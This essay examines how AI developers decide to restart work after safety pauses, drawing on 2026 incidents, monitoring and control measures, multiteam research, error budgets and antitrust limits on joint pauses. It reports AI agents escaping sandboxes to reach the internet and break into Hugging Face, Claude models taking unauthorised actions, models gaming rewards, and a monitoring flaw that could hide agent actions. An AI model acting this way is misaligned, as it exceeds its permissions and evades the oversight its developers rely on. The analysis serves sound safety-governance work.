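On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

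Some news reports give the wrong date for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September, but OpenAI said the pause began eleven days before the 1 October restart, which fits an incident on 20 September.

OpenAI used the pause to attack its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. These tests raised the detection rate in the timing formula, *r*, which is zero while a model is switched off, so eleven days of hard testing can provide better evidence than three months without incident.

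The strength of the evidence is harder to judge. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI claims that the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would catch, perhaps after some harm. The tests also used OpenAI's existing models as attackers, and a training run may produce a better attacker than any of them.

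OpenAI addressed these gaps mainly by cutting frontier training off from the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the post of 23 October that disclosed the restart, calls this "building an offline world". Almost four weeks later, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment, monitoring and security. It also said the attack tests were continuing. OpenAI ended the pause but kept one of its most important restrictions because, as it acknowledges, it can't yet rely on its models' behaviour during training.

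### How quickly can OpenAI stop again?

Since August, OpenAI has also reversed the burden of proof for serious alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers, and this demand continues after the pause ends.

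By November, OpenAI could stop its research models faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, describes a central service that must give permission before a model in OpenAI's research systems can respond. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. If the service fails, every request it covers is blocked until the service works again. At first this blocking rule applied only to research on the most advanced models, and the rest of the research was due to follow within days.

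OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the system's designers had already studied the incident.

Under the earlier formula for a fast return, *v* = *e*<sup>−*R*/*M*</sup>, OpenAI's chance of stopping agents in time depends heavily on how slowly they do harm. If the decision to stop takes the full 30 minutes and agents need 30 hours on average to do harm after the first alert, OpenAI would stop them in time in about 98 per cent of cases. If they need one hour on average, that falls to 61 per cent. The 35-second switch barely changes either figure, because nearly all the delay is in the decision.

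### Anthropic's separate conditions

Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July and a fourth that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In all four, Anthropic's Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The first three happened in a partner's testing environment, so Anthropic needed changes both inside and outside the company.

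Anthropic resumed its internal tests once it had a program that detects and blocks escape attempts in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched the records of recent tests. It found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found faulty settings that models had made use of. It was still correcting those settings when it published the post.

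For external tests, it asked every partner working with pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to verifying the sandbox's settings before every evaluation, stating the limits in the instructions, monitoring the model continuously and checking that the task can be solved. The last check matters because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed after several weeks.

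The training environments resumed in groups, most of them by the end of August. The rest were waiting either for a person to review them or for a new version of the monitoring program. These are the clearest step-down criteria in either company's record, because each group still on hold had a stated condition for its return.

Anthropic had tried a similar method that April, when it froze all changes to its main models' training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

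Some experimental evidence supports making this a condition. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The resulting model attacked simulated computer systems in pursuit of a high score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly. Removing bad environments therefore probably reduces the danger, although Anthropic doesn't claim that they are the only cause, and it used a far higher concentration of them than normal training would.

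The certificates depended on human reviewers, and Anthropic found that these reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, and set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most had met them by early summer. But the effort had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the incidents happened. A team could therefore meet all its criteria and still be exposed to this risk.

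Anthropic restarted most of the work before it could fully explain why its models had behaved as they did. The IAEA's guide allows this if restrictions contain the danger, but in Anthropic's case the restrictions have to work even if the models haven't improved. In a later post on the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added tests for such misbehaviour, but still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to detect reliably.

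The one other kind of restart in 2026 involved going back to an earlier version of a model. In February Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a saved copy. Unlike a corroded reactor, a model can sometimes be restored to an earlier state. This removes the known problem with little lost work, provided that somebody notices in time and the saved copy predates the problem.

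### What do the written rules require?

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a model at the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. This is a condition for continuing work, but like the IAEA's "significant", it has no numerical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August OpenAI said it would expand the framework to cover training more fully.

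On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed more detailed rules for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the proposal, nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational".

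Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the main steps:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, covering the model's training, its sandbox and the monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
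4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a fresh security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect immediately.

This is much closer to a designed restart procedure than anything either company had published before. The dissent report is probably its best feature, provided the dissenter can look beyond the training team's evidence. The guidelines also give the board's safety committee access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to check its claims.

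OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it restarted training three days later, so that restart may not have followed every step. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so it is unclear which decisions reach the group.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pauses that summer were narrower than the old pledge described, and Anthropic's August post doesn't cite the policy as a reason for starting or ending them.

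The companies have not published the names of the people who authorised each restart, though they may well have kept records of who did and why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people responsible for safety could veto a restart or only advise on it.

### When the public heard

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in August only after it had ended. The company announced the September pause while it was in force, but took 22 days to disclose the restart. During that time, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought its most capable models were still idle.

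The hazard can return when a safety pause ends, so the people it might harm have more reason to want prompt news of the restart than of the pause. They might not have been able to do much with the news, but a company that runs widely used software could at least have watched its systems more closely.

The scope of the pauses was also easy to misunderstand. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but the company's posts describe a narrower pause. Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but it had paused only the higher-risk environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) was more exact. A dated list of what had stopped, what had resumed and what was still on hold would have prevented most of the confusion.

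### Who checked the fixes?

A developer has strong reasons to end a pause early, because it loses time to its rivals every day and much of the harm from a premature restart would fall on others. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, reports that OpenAI said its pause had set it back against competitors and called for shared rules for all developers. Davis-Besse was under similar pressure but could not restart until it had satisfied the regulator's restart panel. No outside body is known to have had the power to block any AI developer's restart in 2026.

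The closest thing to an inspection was a three-week exercise that began the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the work of two people, one from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI's monitoring system covered, and whether agents could disable or subvert it. From 21 July to 11 August they had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitoring settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

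METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two evaluators have not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the patches worked, though the lack of verification is not evidence that they failed.

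The exercise also covered only the system as it was on or before 21 July, and left out the changes OpenAI was already making. It ended seventeen days before the largest run restarted and more than a month before the September incident. It could therefore help OpenAI decide what to repair, but it was not a check on either restart.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, the day before OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. Most of its paused work had already resumed by then.

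## What carries over to organisations of many teams?

A general can order every crew under their command back to normal. The chief executive of an AI company formally has similar authority, but its research, security, product and safety teams have different goals and information. A pause delays the research team's work and reduces the product team's sales, while the security team will take much of the blame if a model escapes again. When a pause involves several companies, nobody has the authority to order all of them back to normal.

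### Teams of teams

In 2001 the organisational researchers John Mathieu, Michelle Marks and Stephen Zaccaro proposed studying such arrangements as "multiteam systems", meaning two or more teams that depend directly on each other and have different immediate goals but share at least one larger goal. One of their examples was the firefighters, ambulance crews, emergency room staff and recovery teams who treat accident victims. The teams may all work for one organisation, but they often come from several (Mathieu, Luciano and DeChurch, 2018, *Multiteam Systems*). The four teams at an AI developer fit the definition well, but rival developers fit it badly because each can reach most of its goals without the others.

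*Teamwork in Multiteam Systems* (Marks, DeChurch and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea with 184 students in 46 systems. Each system had two two-person teams flying simulated fighter aircraft. One team attacked enemy aircraft and the other attacked ground defences, and together they protected six computer-flown aircraft. The students had 20 minutes to plan each 15-minute mission. Experts rated how well the students coordinated and backed each other up, both within each team and between the two.

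Teamwork within teams accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in a system's score from mission to mission. Coordination between teams accounted for another 4 per cent and joint planning for 11. But the value of coordination between teams depended on the mission. When both teams had to act at the same moment, coordination between them predicted the score and teamwork within them did not. When each team could work separately or in turn, the reverse was true.

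Joint planning helped only when the teams could work separately or in turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that some students planned only for their own team, that others made plans too rigid for a fast mission, and that teams in constant contact could plan as they went.

If the same is true of a stand-down, a good written plan may be enough when the research team can restart jobs without affecting anyone else. But if the security team is moving the monitoring system to new servers while researchers start jobs on those servers, the two teams also need to rehearse together and stay in contact. This inference goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from students who played a flight simulator for an afternoon. The experts also observed the teams' coordination rather than changing it, so something else may explain why the teams that coordinated better scored higher.

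*Leadership in Multiteam Systems* (DeChurch and Marks, 2006) addressed part of that problem by varying leaders' training in a study of 384 students in 64 systems of three teams. Training leaders in strategy or in coordination improved coordination between the teams. Systems whose leaders did these jobs better also performed better, though this second result is still a correlation.

*Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems*, a study of 233 systems, each made up of three specialised six-person teams, found that performance could suffer when ordinary members coordinated across team boundaries. Coordination by the system's leaders and by "boundary spanners", the people who link a team to the others, could help. One likely reason is the number of conversations. Four teams of ten contain 600 possible pairs of people from different teams, while four representatives make only six pairs. A joint stand-down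 should therefore go through a small group with one person from each team.

That group probably works best in one room. Hærem, Valaker and colleagues (2022), in *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, studied a military system whose integration team coordinated strikes on targets that had to be hit quickly. Its performance fell when its members moved from a shared room to separate locations.

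Only one of these studies covers the end of a crisis. *The dynamics of coordination patterns in multiteam systems response to emergency* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2022) followed a Chinese pharmaceutical company through a production emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coordination through the leadership team helped at the height of the crisis, and direct coordination between teams helped afterwards. This finding is a reason to set a date for the central group to hand decisions back to the teams, but it comes from one company.

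### Google's error budget

Some software teams have a civilian version of a safety pause, with a rule for ending it. At Google, product developers want to release new features, and site reliability engineers want to keep services running. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model agreement between the two groups for an invented online game. It attributes about 70 per cent of outages to software changes.

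The agreement sets a target of 99.9 per cent of the game's requests being handled successfully. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the "error budget", so if players send a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. When failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all releases except security fixes and highest-priority repairs. Releases resume when the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

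Suppose that background errors use up half the budget, as in the practice scenarios in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018). If the budget is 1,000 failures every four weeks, background errors account for 500. A bad release then causes 400 more, and another causes 300 more 20 days later. The total is now 1,200, which is over budget, so the team freezes releases. Eight days later the first bad release drops out of the four-week count, the total falls to 800, and the freeze ends.

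Both sides had agreed on the number before the argument began, and either can look it up, so nobody had to persuade a nervous colleague that the game was safe. Players also keep using the game during a freeze, so the team keeps getting evidence, whereas a grounded helicopter provides almost none. If the team resumes releases too early, a few hundred more requests fail and it freezes them again.

In the example, though, the freeze ended without any repairs, because old failures drop out of the count over time. Thurgood partly covers this with a separate rule. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and assign at least one top-priority task to fix the root cause.

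Under the policy, the game's developers may also continue to work on new features if another team's service caused the outage and that team has frozen its own releases to fix it. This leaves the repair to the people who can do it. Even so, Google Cloud (2018) treats a freeze as a last resort and suggests shifting some work from features to reliability first.

A budget like this can't work for catastrophes. Suppose a developer would accept a one in 10,000 chance of disaster in each large training run. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to show that it had met this target, but it may do only a few a year. Even one failure would be the disaster it was trying to prevent.

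It could instead count smaller events, such as attempted escapes or unanswered alarms. But nobody knows how closely their number tracks the chance of a catastrophe, and people can lower the count without lowering the danger. For example, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which would have lowered such a count. So a low count isn't enough to justify ending a pause, though a high one is a good reason to continue it.

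### Several companies pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for AI developers to pause together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
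3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only if certain safety thresholds are reached.

The rule for resuming rightly depends on a condition instead of a date, but it is hard to apply to a company that paused because a rival's model failed. That company may have nothing of its own to fix, and it shouldn't have to wait for its rival to finish repairs. It needs a condition it can meet by itself, such as showing that its model lacks the capability or that its safeguards can contain it.

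Alaga and Schuett described four versions. The versions differ in what makes a developer pause and in how likely they are to break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little, if the developers really have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | Considerable |
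| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests every developer's models | Still a risk, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The risk arises because a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without weighing its benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

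Appeals without such a mechanism have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead says no developer paused, because none could be confident the others would follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem three years later.

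By then the developers themselves were asking for help. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

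In a letter published in September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted cooperation until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race. This exit condition has no measure, so developers could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Six days later, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they called an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs did not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

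Antitrust officials were also wary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Existing guidance on cyber threats probably allows companies to share technical warnings, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements about pace or release dates. So rivals could warn each other about a dangerous flaw with much less legal risk than they could agree on when to restart.

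A law would remove most of this difficulty. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside each company. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

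### How long is a waiting period worth?

Amodei also proposed a hold of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was to improve security and alignment, not to respond to an incident.

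*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these measures would delay the full automation of AI research.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, applied throughout | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, applied throughout | About 2 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because other research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's smaller research projects carried on. Lifland's figures come from an uncertain forecast, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. Still, they are a reason not to judge a pause by its length alone. Anthropic also had aims other than delay. If it uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the pause will have been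 worthwhile even if it barely slows AI progress.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When Pinatubo quietens, PHIVOLCS can return to an alert level it has used before. An AI developer has no settled normal to return to, because the rules it used last year suited the models it had then. The IAEA's idea of a "new normality" therefore applies better to the developer than the military idea of returning to a standing level. The developer has to describe the state it wants to reach, including any restrictions that will stay.

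Expiry dates suit terrorism alerts because officials are slow to end them. Commercial pressure also makes them unsuitable for a developer's safety pause, since everyone could simply wait for the pause to lapse. It is better to let the pause continue until someone signs the restart, and to put the expiry date on the permission to work. Regular reviews would still be necessary, because a security team that fears blame may be as slow to end a pause as homeland security officials are to end an alert.

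Such permission should also expire because a model can gain new abilities during training. A developer could end the permission before its expiry date if the model's score on capability tests passes a set level.

An outside authority like the regulator at Davis-Besse is the hardest part to copy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The newsletter acknowledges a partial check. Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. The disclosure is some evidence that the company delayed the work, but not that the work is now safe.

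These difficulties are arguably familiar, since volcanoes also change and nuclear companies also lose money when they stop operating. This is a fair defence of borrowing from them, provided the borrower also adopts the inconvenient parts. A company that used a restart checklist without a regulator like Davis-Besse's would be judging its own answers.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. His argument has force against applying the full procedure to every small business model, but less if the rules apply only to the most capable models, though small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

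Lifland thinks the whole approach is too weak. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects it to take many years to learn how to build superhuman AI safely. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. Step-down criteria cannot settle this disagreement, because meeting them shows only that a company has dealt with a particular incident. A developer could repair its sandbox, meet every condition and resume work on something that it still should not build.

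### An illustrative plan for four teams

Suppose an AI developer called Calder has research, security, product and safety teams. During training, an AI agent used a faulty setting to leave its sandbox and reach the internet. Calder stopped every job in which a model runs code and barred staff from using its newest model. Customers could still use an older one. Calder and all the numbers below are invented.

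| Choice | Calder's rule |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Security can reproduce and explain the escape, and the repair blocks it. The monitors catch all of 300 planted escape attempts that their designers have not seen. |
| Hold time | Testers attack the repaired sandbox for ten days. If they find another way out, security fixes it and the ten days start again. |
| Sign-off chain | Security and safety review separate evidence in parallel for two days, and either can block the restart. The chief operating officer then decides. |
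| Order of withdrawal | Safety work restarts first and the largest training run last, with at least three days between the later stages. |
| Announcement | Everyone who owns a paused job receives a list of what restarts, when, and what stays off, and must reply before starting. Calder publishes the list a day before each stage. |
| Residual watch | For 60 days after the largest run restarts, any team can stop a job. A job also stops if nobody answers a serious alarm within 15 minutes. |

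The 300 planted attempts measure how well the monitors work. If the monitors catch all of them, they probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of attempts of that kind, though they might still miss a new kind. The ten days come from the earlier timing formula. If there is an even chance that another flaw remains, and testers would find it at a rate of 0.3 a day, ten days without a discovery reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

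Security judges the sandbox from its attack tests, and safety judges the model from its own reading of the training records, so an omission in one team's evidence need not mislead the other. Each reviewer has a named deputy. The chief operating officer can override a block only if the board's safety committee agrees. An outside evaluator with access to the same records publishes a statement on whether Calder met its conditions. The evaluator can't stop the restart, but the statement makes it harder for Calder to hide a broken rule.

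Research and product have no veto, because they would rarely use one to prolong a pause. They can attach written objections like anyone else, and every Monday they report the losses another week's pause would cause. If the pause continues, security and safety must say which condition Calder hasn't met and who is working on it.

Counting from the day the repair is in place, the earliest possible timetable is:

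| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attack tests and safety experiments begin on the repaired system |
| 12 | Small training runs restart without internet access |
| 15 | Staff can use the newest model again |
| 18 | The largest training run restarts, also without internet access |
| 78 | The residual watch ends |

Each team sends one representative to a meeting in the same room, daily until day 32 and then weekly. On day 78 the group disbands and the teams take back their ordinary decisions. The clearance for the largest run also expires that day, or earlier if the model passes a set score on capability tests. Security and safety must then review the run again before it can continue. Internet access during training needs a separate decision with its own conditions.

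The assumed rate of 0.3 a day is the least certain number in the plan, but Calder can check it. Before the next incident, Calder could hide known flaws in a copy of the sandbox and time how long the testers take to find them. If they find flaws at only half the assumed rate, the hold time should be about twenty days.
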